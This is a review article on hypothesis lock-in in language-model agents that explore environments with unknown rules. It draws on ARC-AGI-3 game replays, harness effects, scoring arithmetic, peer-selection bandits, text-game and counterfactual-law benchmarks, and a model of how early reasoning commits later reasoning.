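# Hypothesis lock-in in language-model agents exploring unfamiliar environments, and the methods proposed to escape it

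## Acting in an environment whose rules are unknown

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions in sequence and reads the result of each. Most agents start with instructions, such as a task description, a manual, or an interface with labelled buttons. Researchers also place them in environments without instructions, chiefly puzzle games and simulated laboratories, where an agent has to find out by acting what its actions do and often what counts as success. The agent guesses a rule, acts on it, and should revise or drop it when the results contradict it. Hypothesis lock-in occurs when the agent instead settles on one explanation before the evidence warrants it and stops testing alternatives.

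### The task

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, give a compact formal statement of the problem. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, which the agent may not see in full. The agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ from a known list. The environment then moves to a new state according to a transition function T:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

A success condition G equals 1 for any state that completes the task. The agent knows the list of actions but neither T nor G. It also has the interaction history Hₜ, the ordered record of observations, actions and results so far. It aims to complete the task in as few actions as possible.

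An agent can see everything on the screen and still not know T. In Turn On Lights, an environment in *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the agent must turn on all the lights and can see at every step which ones are on. Hidden logical couplings determine which other lights change when it toggles one, and these couplings differ from episode to episode.

In this setting, a hypothesis is a claim about how the environment works that predicts what an action will do. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) represents a hypothesis as a mapping from experiments to outcomes, so an agent can use it to predict an experiment's outcome and compare the prediction with the result. The agent's world model is its whole account of the environment, whether in prose, in code or implicit in its reasoning.

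In the discovery tasks that Yu and colleagues study, the agent finishes by submitting a hypothesis, which the scorer compares with the hidden mechanism. In a game, the agent doesn't have to submit a hypothesis, so it can satisfy G with a wrong idea of T, and the error may not show until it causes trouble several levels later.

### Why early commitment is tempting

Each action can bring the agent closer to success and also yields evidence about the rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), from the organisation behind the benchmark described below, divides a player's actions into exploration (probing the environment) and execution (applying a strategy). One move often serves both purposes. For example, pressing an arrow key for the first time shows what the key does and may also move the player's character towards the exit. The two purposes conflict once the agent has a plan that seems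 to work, because the move that would best expose an error in the plan is usually not the plan's next move.

A fixed budget of actions makes this worse. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built tasks around this problem in *Failing to Explore*. In one, the agent uncovers rewards on the nodes of a tree and may only query nodes next to those it has already uncovered. Some branches, the traps, give high rewards for the first few nodes and then hardly improve, while the good branches start low and climb steadily. An agent that follows the early rewards is using the evidence it has, but to find the evidence that would correct it, it would have to go far down a branch that looks poor at the start.

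In a companion task, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve. For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a simple heuristic that uses 80% of its budget on spread-out samples before it refines anything. The language models tended to find a local peak early and use most of their remaining budget near it.

### The inquiry cycle, on one small game

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described inquiry as a cycle of proposing an explanation, deriving its predictions, and testing them against experience. Revision, which restarts the cycle with a changed explanation, should count as a separate step here because an agent can do the other three properly and still fail to revise.

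One example is LS20, a game with no text explaining its rules. The player steers a figure across a map to a goal. The figure can enter the goal only when a "key", a small shape in the lower left corner of the screen, matches the goal's pattern in shape, colour and orientation. Certain floor tiles change the key.

On the first level the key needs a single turn. The player walks over a white plus and the screen flashes. Two explanations fit:

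- The plus was an item, the figure has collected it, and collecting it opens the goal.
- The plus is a switch that turns the key, and the goal opens because the key now matches.

Both hypotheses predict that the goal will open, so walking there will succeed without showing which one is right. Stepping on the plus again is a discriminating experiment, an action whose outcome rival hypotheses predict differently. Nothing should happen if the plus is gone, but if it is a switch, the key should turn again and no longer match. The player keeps the hypothesis that fits the result and takes it to level 2, where the key needs three turns. A player who still thought the plus was an item to collect would touch it only once in that level and find the goal shut.

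Aioanei and colleagues analysed 18 human playthroughs, and in nine of them the player turned the key again before entering the goal. In the model playthrough they traced move by move, the model assumed it had collected the plus, went straight to the goal, and corrected itself several replies later. Humans do not always run this extra test either. In a separate set of six recordings, five players touched the plus exactly once on that level.

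The cycle can break at any point. An agent may propose too few hypotheses. If it takes the important tile for decoration, it will never think to experiment on it. It may have the right idea but derive a wrong prediction, perhaps because its code misreads positions on the board. It may also choose a test that cannot refute its theory. Aioanei and colleagues count an action as a test only if the agent takes it because of a prediction and then compares the result with that prediction, and they call a test adequate only if its outcome could refute the rule. Even after an adequate test, the agent may misread the result, or read it correctly and carry on as before. Winning can also stop the cycle, because the next level loads before the agent has answered the question about the plus.

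Yu and colleagues sorted the failures of a research agent into four types that fall roughly along the same path:

| Error type | What goes wrong | Where the cycle breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The agent considers too narrow a range of hypotheses | Propose |
| Implementation | The idea is sound but the code or formula is wrong | Predict |
| Grounding | The agent's own data do not support its claim | Test |
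| Cognitive | The agent recognises conflicting evidence and keeps its belief | Revise |

The match between types and stages is loose. A coding slip can spoil a test as easily as a prediction.

### What counts as lock-in

An agent is in hypothesis lock-in when it plans its actions on one hypothesis and has stopped looking for observations that would distinguish that hypothesis from a rival, even though it has actions left and its history does not rule out the rival. The rival must predict something different in situations the agent is likely to meet. In the more serious form, the agent keeps a hypothesis that its history already contradicts.

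Under this definition, a player can commit early without being locked in. A player who steps on the plus twice and sees the key turn both times has good reason to drop the collecting hypothesis. A player can also be locked in to a correct guess. Someone who guesses "switch" after one touch and never checks is right by luck, but strictly speaking this is still lock-in, though it does no harm until a level where the guess fails.

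*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) uses "premature commitment" only for settling early in a way that prevents useful revision. Its experiment suggests that premature commitment cannot be identified from consistent behaviour alone. Mehta and Datta had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions with a search tool, ten times each, and measured how similar its internal states were across runs at the fourth step. More similar states were associated with more consistent behaviour. But average similarity was 0.903 for questions the model consistently got right and 0.932 for those it consistently got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. Diagnosing lock-in therefore requires examining what evidence the agent had and which tests it skipped.

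The opposite failure is never settling on a hypothesis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which GPT-5.5 named the correct mechanic, a mirror reflection, but didn't build a plan on that idea and instead compared the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong, one after another. An agent like this needs help committing, and advice to consider more alternatives would probably make the problem worse.

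An agent can learn from repeating a failed action if the action sometimes fails by chance. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses text puzzles in which a key normally opens a chest, but in some worlds the lock has changed and the key never works. One failure is ambiguous because the key may have jammed. As an illustration, suppose a good key jams one time in four and the agent starts with a 10% belief that the lock has changed. After one failure, the probability of a changed lock is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 31%. After two failures it is 64%, and after three 88%. It is therefore sensible to try the key a second time but not a tenth. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, the agent learns nothing from even a second try.

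A locked-in agent may still vary its actions, for example by trying a dozen different routes to the wrong goal. It can also repeat the same failed action. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent unlocks a door on its fifteenth step, sees that the door is still closed, and spends all its remaining steps trying to walk through it.

### The harness

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so a separate program, the harness, has to show it the game, carry out its moves and store what happened. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes the harness as shaping what the model observes and retains, which actions it has, how it recovers from failure and how much computation it uses. The environment generates the full history Hₜ, and the harness determines how much of it reaches the model.

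OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

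Harnesses can also hide information in less obvious ways. Aioanei and colleagues used a harness that stores every board, but its images show only the current board and the cells that changed. In 2,832 of 4,434 turns, the model played several actions at once and could see the intermediate boards only by retrieving them from the record.

An agent that persists despite contrary evidence may be locked in, or its harness may have removed the evidence. ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% under these harnesses, respectively, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

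### ARC-AGI-3 and its score

Much of the evidence on lock-in comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and describes in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 turn-based games played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. Each game offers some subset of five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. The games rely only on what the designers call core knowledge, namely that objects persist, shapes have symmetries, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The official prompt opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and contains nothing about the rules.

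Every game is designed with at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. An attempt at a level ends when the agent completes it or reaches a game-over state. The agent can also restart the level at any time, which uses one action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private for testing models through their developers' interfaces, and 55 fully private for its competition. Researchers outside the foundation mostly work with the public games, which are easier and cover fewer mechanics.

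The score is relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. For each level ARC Prize takes a human baseline h from members of the public playing the game for the first time. It ranks those who finished the level by their number of actions and picks the upper median, which is third place among four or five finishers. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and an agent that does not complete it scores zero. The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum.

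In the report's example, a level has a baseline of 10 actions. An agent that needs 100 actions scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions, it would score 25%.

The game score is an average of the level scores, each weighted by its level number. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so an agent that finishes only the first four levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%. If it matched the human baseline on levels 1 to 3 and took twice the baseline number of actions on level 4, it would get (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 46.7%. RHAE is the mean score over all games.

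Scores from the benchmark's first weeks used a slightly different formula. On April 14, 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new formula raised scores by about half a point.

On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on scores, since a level finished at that point would earn only 4%.

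ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game. Reasoning, running code and rereading the record don't count, so an agent can check a hypothesis against its own history without lowering its RHAE, though this still takes computing time. Experiments in the game do use actions, but on early levels they lower the game score only slightly. LS20 has seven levels, so level 1 carries 1/28 of the score. If the agent tests its rule there by stepping on the plus a second time, it undoes the match. With four orientations, it needs three further touches to restore it, perhaps eight extra moves in total. Against a baseline of, say, 15 actions, the level score falls from 100% to 43%, and the game score by about two points. An agent that skips the test, keeps the wrong rule and gets stuck on level 3 cannot score more than 3/28, or 11%.

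The model does not know this arithmetic because, as OpenAI points out, nobody tells it how ARC Prize will score its play. The pressure it can observe comes from the game itself. In LS20, the sources of that pressure are a bar that shrinks as the figure moves and a small number of lives.

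## What lock-in looks like in recorded play

ARC Prize records every ARC-AGI-3 run move by move, along with any reasoning the model returns, so a researcher can find the step at which a wrong idea took hold. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a post on ARC Prize's blog dated May 1, 2026, covers 160 of these recordings, from runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. By November 2026 the strongest models were scoring close to 100%, at least when the harness preserved their reasoning. The recordings are still useful because, unlike the scores, they show how a failure unfolds.

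### How ARC Prize read the recordings

ARC Prize downloaded the logs of both models' runs on the public games and wrote a winning strategy for each game as the correct answer. It asked coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code) to compare the model's reasoning with that strategy and find where the reasoning went wrong. It then looked for patterns, first across each model's games and then across the two models, and a human checked the findings.

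A reader who already knows the answer tends to mistake a passing remark for a discovery, so a finding that the model "knew" something by step 4 may be too generous. In its article, ARC Prize calls one failure mode the most dominant but doesn't report how many runs showed it, or how many of the coding agents' findings the human rejected. The examples are therefore better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

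The two models' traces also come from different conditions. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default test, so ARC Prize used a separate "analysis mode" meant to elicit how the model interpreted the game and what it considered trying next. The official 0.43% score does not come from that mode. Having to keep describing its interpretation may well lead a model to list more interpretations, which complicates the comparison with Opus 4.7.

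ARC Prize sorted its findings into three failure modes:

- The model sees what an action does to an object but does not work out what the effect is for. This is the one ARC Prize calls dominant.
- The model mistakes the game for one it knows from its training data, such as Tetris, Sokoban or Boulder Dash, and wastes actions on that game's rules.
- The model completes a level without understanding why, and takes the misunderstanding into the next level.

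### Four games

In CD82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a picture in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified that one action turned the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed another action pour or dip the paint. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the bucket to suit the picture and then dip it, and it scored zero. It had learned part of the transition function T but had not found the success condition G.

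This may not be lock-in, since ARC Prize does not report that Opus 4.7 kept to a rival theory of CD82. Its reasoning may never have included the idea of copying the picture. The harness may also have contributed to the failure. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past CD82's first level, and that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness kept its reasoning and summarised old context. But Opus 4.7 made its two observations within the first six steps, so forgetting doesn't obviously explain why it failed to connect them.

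In CN04 Opus 4.7 did settle on a theory. By step 23 it had correctly found that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it wrongly took the aim to be making whole shapes overlap. By step 60 it was also treating the top row of the screen as a sign of progress. ARC Prize describes the theory as a mixture of progress, timer and conversion, and reports that the model spent the opening of the game clicking around on the basis of it. It scored zero here too. A false sign of progress is especially harmful because the agent uses it to judge everything else it tries. If the top row changes after a click, the click seems to have worked, and the agent counts the change as support for its theory even though it has nothing to do with winning.

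The clearest case of lock-in is in the game KA59. Opus 4.7 completed level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleports the active character. The player can switch between the game's two characters, and a switch may have looked like a teleport. Level 1 was easy enough that the moves worked anyway. On level 2, which requires the player to match shapes and push, Opus 4.7 turned the teleport theory into a fixed rule that clicking each target fills it, and the run never recovered.

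As with the plus in LS20, winning level 1 was not evidence for teleporting over any other explanation that predicted the same moves would win. If clicks on the level 2 targets kept failing to fill them, the model was keeping a rule despite evidence against it in its history.

In AR25, by contrast, Opus 4.7 lost track of a correct idea. By step 4 it had recognised that movement was mirrored, and it then completed level 1. At step 227, on level 2, it discovered that the player can also move the mirror's axis, but it then turned to rules that do not exist in the game, such as punching holes. Although Opus 4.7's mistake in KA59 was keeping a theory it needed to drop, ARC Prize groups the two runs together because in both a win on level 1 gave the model confidence in a bad strategy for level 2.

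Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on KA59, where it had misread the controls, but only 0.15% on AR25, where it had understood them. In a game with six or more levels, completing level 1 alone can earn at most 1/21 of the score, or 4.8%. Within that range, the gap between the two scores mainly reflects how many actions the model used compared with human players, rather than how well it understood the controls.

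### A confident wrong theory and no settled theory

ARC Prize describes the difference between the two models in terms of compression, meaning the reduction of many observations to a theory. Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into a wrong theory and acted on it, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing them at all. Opus 4.7 learned what actions do more quickly but was also more likely to accept a false pattern. GPT-5.5 considered a wider range of ideas, which made it more likely to mention the right one but less likely to build a plan on it. In KA59, for example, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but it never committed to that reading. It did much the same with the mirror effect in AR25.

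ARC Prize also reports that GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* calls this a baseless assumption that ended any chance of progress. But the model output it quotes is more tentative. GPT-5.5 introduced the idea with "Then again" and wrote that the game "could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". This reads more like another guess in a series than lock-in to Breakout.

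The contrast matters for any remedy that only makes the agent doubt itself. A reminder that it might be wrong could have helped Opus 4.7 in KA59, because it needed to drop the click theory. In CN04, the same reminder could just as easily have led it to abandon rotating and placing, which was right, and keep trusting the false sign of progress. In CD82 the agent may have had no theory to doubt, and in AR25 GPT-5.5 was already doubting a correct one. To help in all these cases, a remedy would have to identify which belief to test, what result would settle it, and when the agent should stop doubting and act. The contrast rests on two models, one of them in a special mode, so it is weak evidence about how either company's models behave in general.

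### Choosing between two peers

A model's reasoning can be open to interpretation, so *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks only at choices. An agent has to hand arithmetic questions to one of two peers, A or B. A answers correctly with probability 0.6 and B with 0.5, but the agent doesn't know this. Before each choice, it sees how often it has used each peer and how well that peer did. The paper plots how often Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each picked A across 30 runs of 50 rounds.

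A sensible agent would try both peers for a while and then mostly use A, the better one. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard algorithm that Choi and colleagues ran for comparison, behaved this way. The language models instead picked A either nearly every time or hardly ever, depending on the run. They committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, whether or not it was the better one.

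How early the models stopped testing is a stronger sign of lock-in than which peer they ended up with. An agent can end up with the wrong peer without being locked in, because the gap between the peers is small and 50 rounds are few. Even if an agent asked each peer exactly 25 questions, B would be ahead about one time in five and level with A about one time in eleven.

An early commitment can become permanent. Suppose an agent can ask peer A, which is right 60% of the time, or peer B, which is right 50% of the time. It tries each once, then always uses the one with the better success rate so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first one right. A's success rate is then 0%, and B's can never fall that low, so the agent never asks A again. In these runs, one in five, the agent gets an average of 0.1 fewer correct answers per round than it would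 by always asking A.

Choi and colleagues prove a result of this kind. In a case they construct, always choosing the peer with the best record leads to expected losses that grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. With their own method, MACE, and under a simplified model of the peers, losses grow no faster than √T log T. MACE estimates how useful each peer will be and adds a bonus for uncertainty. If the agent goes only by each peer's record, the bonus reduces to

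α / √(λ + n)

where n is the number of times the agent has asked that peer, and α and λ are constants. The favourite's bonus shrinks with every use while the neglected peer's stays the same, which can bring the neglected peer back into play.

Choi and colleagues also ran trials in which several models exchange and revise answers, using agents that had the same information as MACE and a prompt to balance exploration and exploitation. These agents often did worse than agents that picked peers at random. This fits the concern about remedies that only add doubt, since a general request to explore includes no guidance on whom to ask next or when to stop.

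The two-peer task is far simpler than a game with hidden rules. The agent is given both options from the start and only has to estimate two numbers, so its failure cannot come from not generating the right hypothesis. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models stop testing too early, but it doesn't apply to cases like CD82, where the model may never have generated the right hypothesis.

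### Official scores over 2026

Newer models soon outscored those in the replay study. Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5% around the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. At about that time, ARC Prize also reworded its default prompt to invite models to carry context forward, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on July 9. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this model scored 30.2% on July 24 and won five public games that no model had beaten before.

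By autumn the top scores were at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% on November 10 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% on November 9, but does not name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results ARC Prize released on December 4, attributes the 100% to the Provider Adapter and gives lower scores under the Standard harness.

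| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| May 1 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

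The May date is when the replay study appeared, and the later dates come from ARC Prize's list. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is listed under the Provider Adapter by inference, because Faisal gives its Standard score as 81.2%. Mixing the two columns exaggerates the progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the figures come from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness alone, the best score still rose from under 1% in May to 81.2% in November.

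Some new models still scored low on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC Prize's list, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% on October 15 and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17% on October 19, about the same as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in spring. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 (November 5). ARC-AGI-2 gives the model examples from which to infer a rule, while ARC-AGI-3 requires it to act to get the evidence. The gap suggests that inferring a rule and gathering evidence are separate skills, though ARC-AGI-3 also requires more memory and planning.

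With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a human. Before the launch, it had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. A model that plays this efficiently on most levels cannot often be stuck for long, though brief lock-in is still possible, since it can hold a wrong rule and drop it before using many actions.

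### Text games with and without the rules

If models play efficiently once they understand a game, their main problem should be finding the rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 handmade text games. Each observation is a short string, usually one line, and each action is a single character. The player isn't told the rules or how to win a level. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves start telling the truth when knights outnumber them.

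Each level in DiG-bench has a step limit, but players gain nothing by finishing early. Many games also have a creative mode, a sandbox where steps don't count towards the limit. An agent therefore has less reason to commit early than in ARC-AGI-3, where every experiment in the game uses up scored actions.

Battleday and colleagues describe a playthrough in which the player learns on level 2 to build a bridge by activating a certain item. On level 3, the barrier is three characters wide and the bridge is too short. The player enters creative mode, experiments, and finds that standing on a tilde makes the bridge three times as long. By then the player can no longer win the current attempt, so they wait out the remaining steps, restart, carry the tilde to the barrier and cross. Opus 4.7 faced a similar problem on level 2 of KA59, but kept clicking after a rule that had worked stopped working.

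At least one person won each of the 70 games at the first attempt, though the players included academics and members of puzzle communities and were not a sample of the public. Between May 13 and August 11, 2026, Battleday and colleagues ran eight models on all 70 games. Claude Opus 5 won the most, with 50, and Qwen 3.6 27B won the fewest, with one. On the 20 hardest games, the eight models had only 9 wins between them. An agent built on Opus 5 had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did no better on these 20 than Opus 5 did in a basic harness.

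In the key control, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and win condition, but no strategies or sequences of moves. Gemini won 69 of the 70 games with the description and 18 without it. In the one game it didn't win, it completed seven of eight levels, compared with two when it had to find the rules itself. It also almost stopped using creative mode, as expected given that it had little left to find out.

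So in at least 51 games, Gemini could plan and carry out a win but had not worked out the rules it needed. Lost context cannot explain this, because the harness carried Gemini's reasoning forward and none of its runs outgrew the context window. But Battleday and colleagues noticed that its play seemed to get worse as the history grew, so a short statement of the rules may also have helped by sparing it a search through a long record. Most games had only one run per model, and a few Gemini runs counted as losses because they hit a spending limit, but neither problem is large enough to account for a difference of 51 games.

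Battleday and colleagues also rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini completed every level, averaging 29 steps per level against 47 for humans, although the medians were almost equal (24 for Gemini and 23 for humans). The text versions are not exact copies, since some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result still suggests that part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 is seeing the board. Misreading the board may also have caused some of the errors in the replay study. In CN04, for example, a model that misjudges where two shapes touch can run a good test and draw the wrong conclusion.

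The control shows that discovering the rules is the bottleneck for Gemini in these games, but it cannot show how much of that is lock-in. Stating the rules helps a model that was fixed on a different rule, but it also helps one that never thought of the graves of roses, or that thought of them and moved on. Because the statement includes the win condition, the control also doesn't separate ignorance of T from ignorance of G. Gemini did experiment when it lacked the rules, but Battleday and colleagues do not report whether its experiments could have refuted what it believed at the time. Giving the model a list of candidate rules that includes the right one would come closer to isolating lock-in, because the model would have the missing idea but would still need to choose the test and accept the result.

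## Where the first explanation comes from and why it persists

After only a few actions, an agent has seen little of its environment, so its first explanation has to come mostly from what the model learned in training. That explanation may persist because the model builds on what it has already written, or because the harness has dropped the reasoning and observations that would correct it.

### Familiar explanations from training

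Some of the replays that ARC Prize studied suggest that a model's first guess comes from prior knowledge. In one, GPT-5.5 compared LS20 to Breakout. But a replay can't show what the model would have guessed if it had never learned about Breakout. A better test compares two tasks that differ only in whether the model's prior knowledge fits them.

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs from scientific laws. A simulator follows a real law in the original version of a task and an altered one in the counterfactual version. The altered law has different coefficients or exponents, a nonlinear transformation, or a new interaction between inputs. As an illustration, a force that falls with the square of the distance might fall with some other power. The agent can set the same inputs and measure the same quantities in both versions, and it must submit a formula. Under the strict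 standard, the formula must match the true one exactly and predict unseen cases within a set tolerance.

Zhao and colleagues gave nine models four observations per task on 20 laws from the history of science, with three runs each. On the original laws, the models met the strict standard in 18% to 67% of runs. On the altered laws, none of them met it even once. (The paper gives the average for the original laws as 58.6%, but the figures for the nine models average about 52%.)

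Some of the success on the historical laws was recall. GPT-6 Astra had a prediction score of 0.64 on these laws without any observations, where 1 means perfect predictions. Its score without observations was 0.32 on laws from papers published between April 30 and September 15, 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs.

The drop to zero suggests that familiar laws get in the way, but altered laws may also be harder to fit, and four observations may not be enough to determine them. The recent laws help separate these explanations. Those laws should not have been in the models' training data, yet altering them still cut the nine models' average success rate from about 17% to about 9%, so something besides familiarity makes altered laws hard. (Here too, the paper's text gives a higher average for the original laws, 21.3%, than any of the nine models reached.) The drop was smaller than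 for the historical laws, as expected if familiarity also matters. But Zhao and colleagues altered the two collections by different methods, so the difference between the drops does not measure the effect of familiarity.

The wrong answers also provide evidence about lock-in, because a model locked in to a textbook law should submit that law. GPT-6 Astra's most common failure, at 48%, was not recovering the exact equation, and Zhao and colleagues note that the stronger models tended to fit polynomials. That is closer to curve fitting than to lock-in. About half of the failures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were wrong relations, a category that may include the textbook law but isn't limited to it.

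Zhao and colleagues also ran a version that comes close to giving the model a list of candidate rules. The agent receives both laws, combined in one formula:

G(x; s) = (1 − s) g(x) + s g′(x)

Here g is the original law, g′ is the altered one, and the hidden value of s is either 0 or 1. On the recent laws, GPT-6 Astra solved over 95% of tasks in both versions after one experiment, under a weaker standard that requires only accurate predictions. When it had to come up with the formula itself, it solved 30.6% of the altered laws within eight experiments it chose.

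GPT-6 Astra readily accepted an unfamiliar law once it saw it, which suggests that the prior harms the agent mainly by limiting which explanations it thinks of, and less by making it defend a familiar one against the data. But the agent chose between the two formulas with a fresh start, so the experiment doesn't show how it would treat the altered law after fifty moves of acting on the original one.

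Familiarity with a game does not always affect how well a model plays it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways, for example by turning the board into a grid of numbers in which every winning line adds up to 15. Models often recognised the game under the lighter disguises and rarely under the heavier ones, yet they played about equally well throughout. Because the models had the rules and did not need to guess them, the result is evidence about memorised strategies and has little bearing on where a first hypothesis comes from.

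### Reasoning that builds on its own beginning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn this into an account of lock-in that they call the commitment model. Given a question q, a language model with parameters θ first draws an initial hypothesis h₀:

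h₀ ~ P_θ(· | q)

It then writes its reasoning token by token, and each token R_t depends on the question, the initial hypothesis and the reasoning so far:

R_t ~ P_θ(· | q, h₀, R₁, …, R_{t−1})

Finally, it gives an answer and a confidence level based on the question and the whole chain of reasoning. A real language model doesn't draw h₀ as a separate step. Hiremath and Hiremath treat the first few tokens of its reasoning as h₀.

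From this they derive that longer reasoning raises confidence without improving accuracy. They measure a chain's consistency as the fraction of its tokens that support h₀, and assume that support for h₀ becomes no less likely as the chain grows and that confidence rises with consistency. Whether the answer is right depends only on h₀, so further reasoning cannot correct a mistake.

The assumption about support already contains much of the conclusion, because later text can depend on h₀ without agreeing with it. If a model first supposes that the plus in LS20 is an item to collect, it may then build on that idea or look for reasons against it, and the formula alone does not determine which.

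Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 47 trick questions, such as whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. They used four prompts requiring different amounts of reasoning, from a direct answer to a thorough solution that tries several approaches and checks the work. They ran each question three times per prompt, and the model rated its confidence from 0 to 1 after answering.

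| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points |

Accuracy was 28 points higher with heavy reasoning than with none, and the gap was half as large. If h₀ decided everything, accuracy would have stayed level and the gap would not have shrunk. Mean confidence was between 95% and 99% under every prompt, so it had almost no room to rise. The dip in accuracy at medium reasoning fits the commitment model better, but it could easily be noise, since each prompt had only roughly 40 to 50 usable answers.

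Hiremath and Hiremath's main claim is that a little reasoning can make calibration worse. They report an expected calibration error of 0.044 with no reasoning and 0.104 with light reasoning. This error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers grouped by confidence. It can never be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and mean accuracy, which was 0.493 with no reasoning and 0.249 with light reasoning. At least one set of numbers must be wrong, so the calibration curve is not usable evidence. Also, only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable, and a model that hedges is probably less likely to give a usable answer, which would make the remaining answers look overconfident.

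Hiremath and Hiremath also point to a syllogism that the model got wrong with full confidence, both without reasoning and with light reasoning. The repeated error shows that the model tends to start from the same wrong idea, which suggests the idea came from its training. It does not show that early reasoning trapped later reasoning, because the second run did not include any text from the first.

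The main objection to the commitment model is that language models sometimes correct themselves partway through. Hiremath and Hiremath accept this, especially for heavy reasoning, and say it partly explains why accuracy rose.

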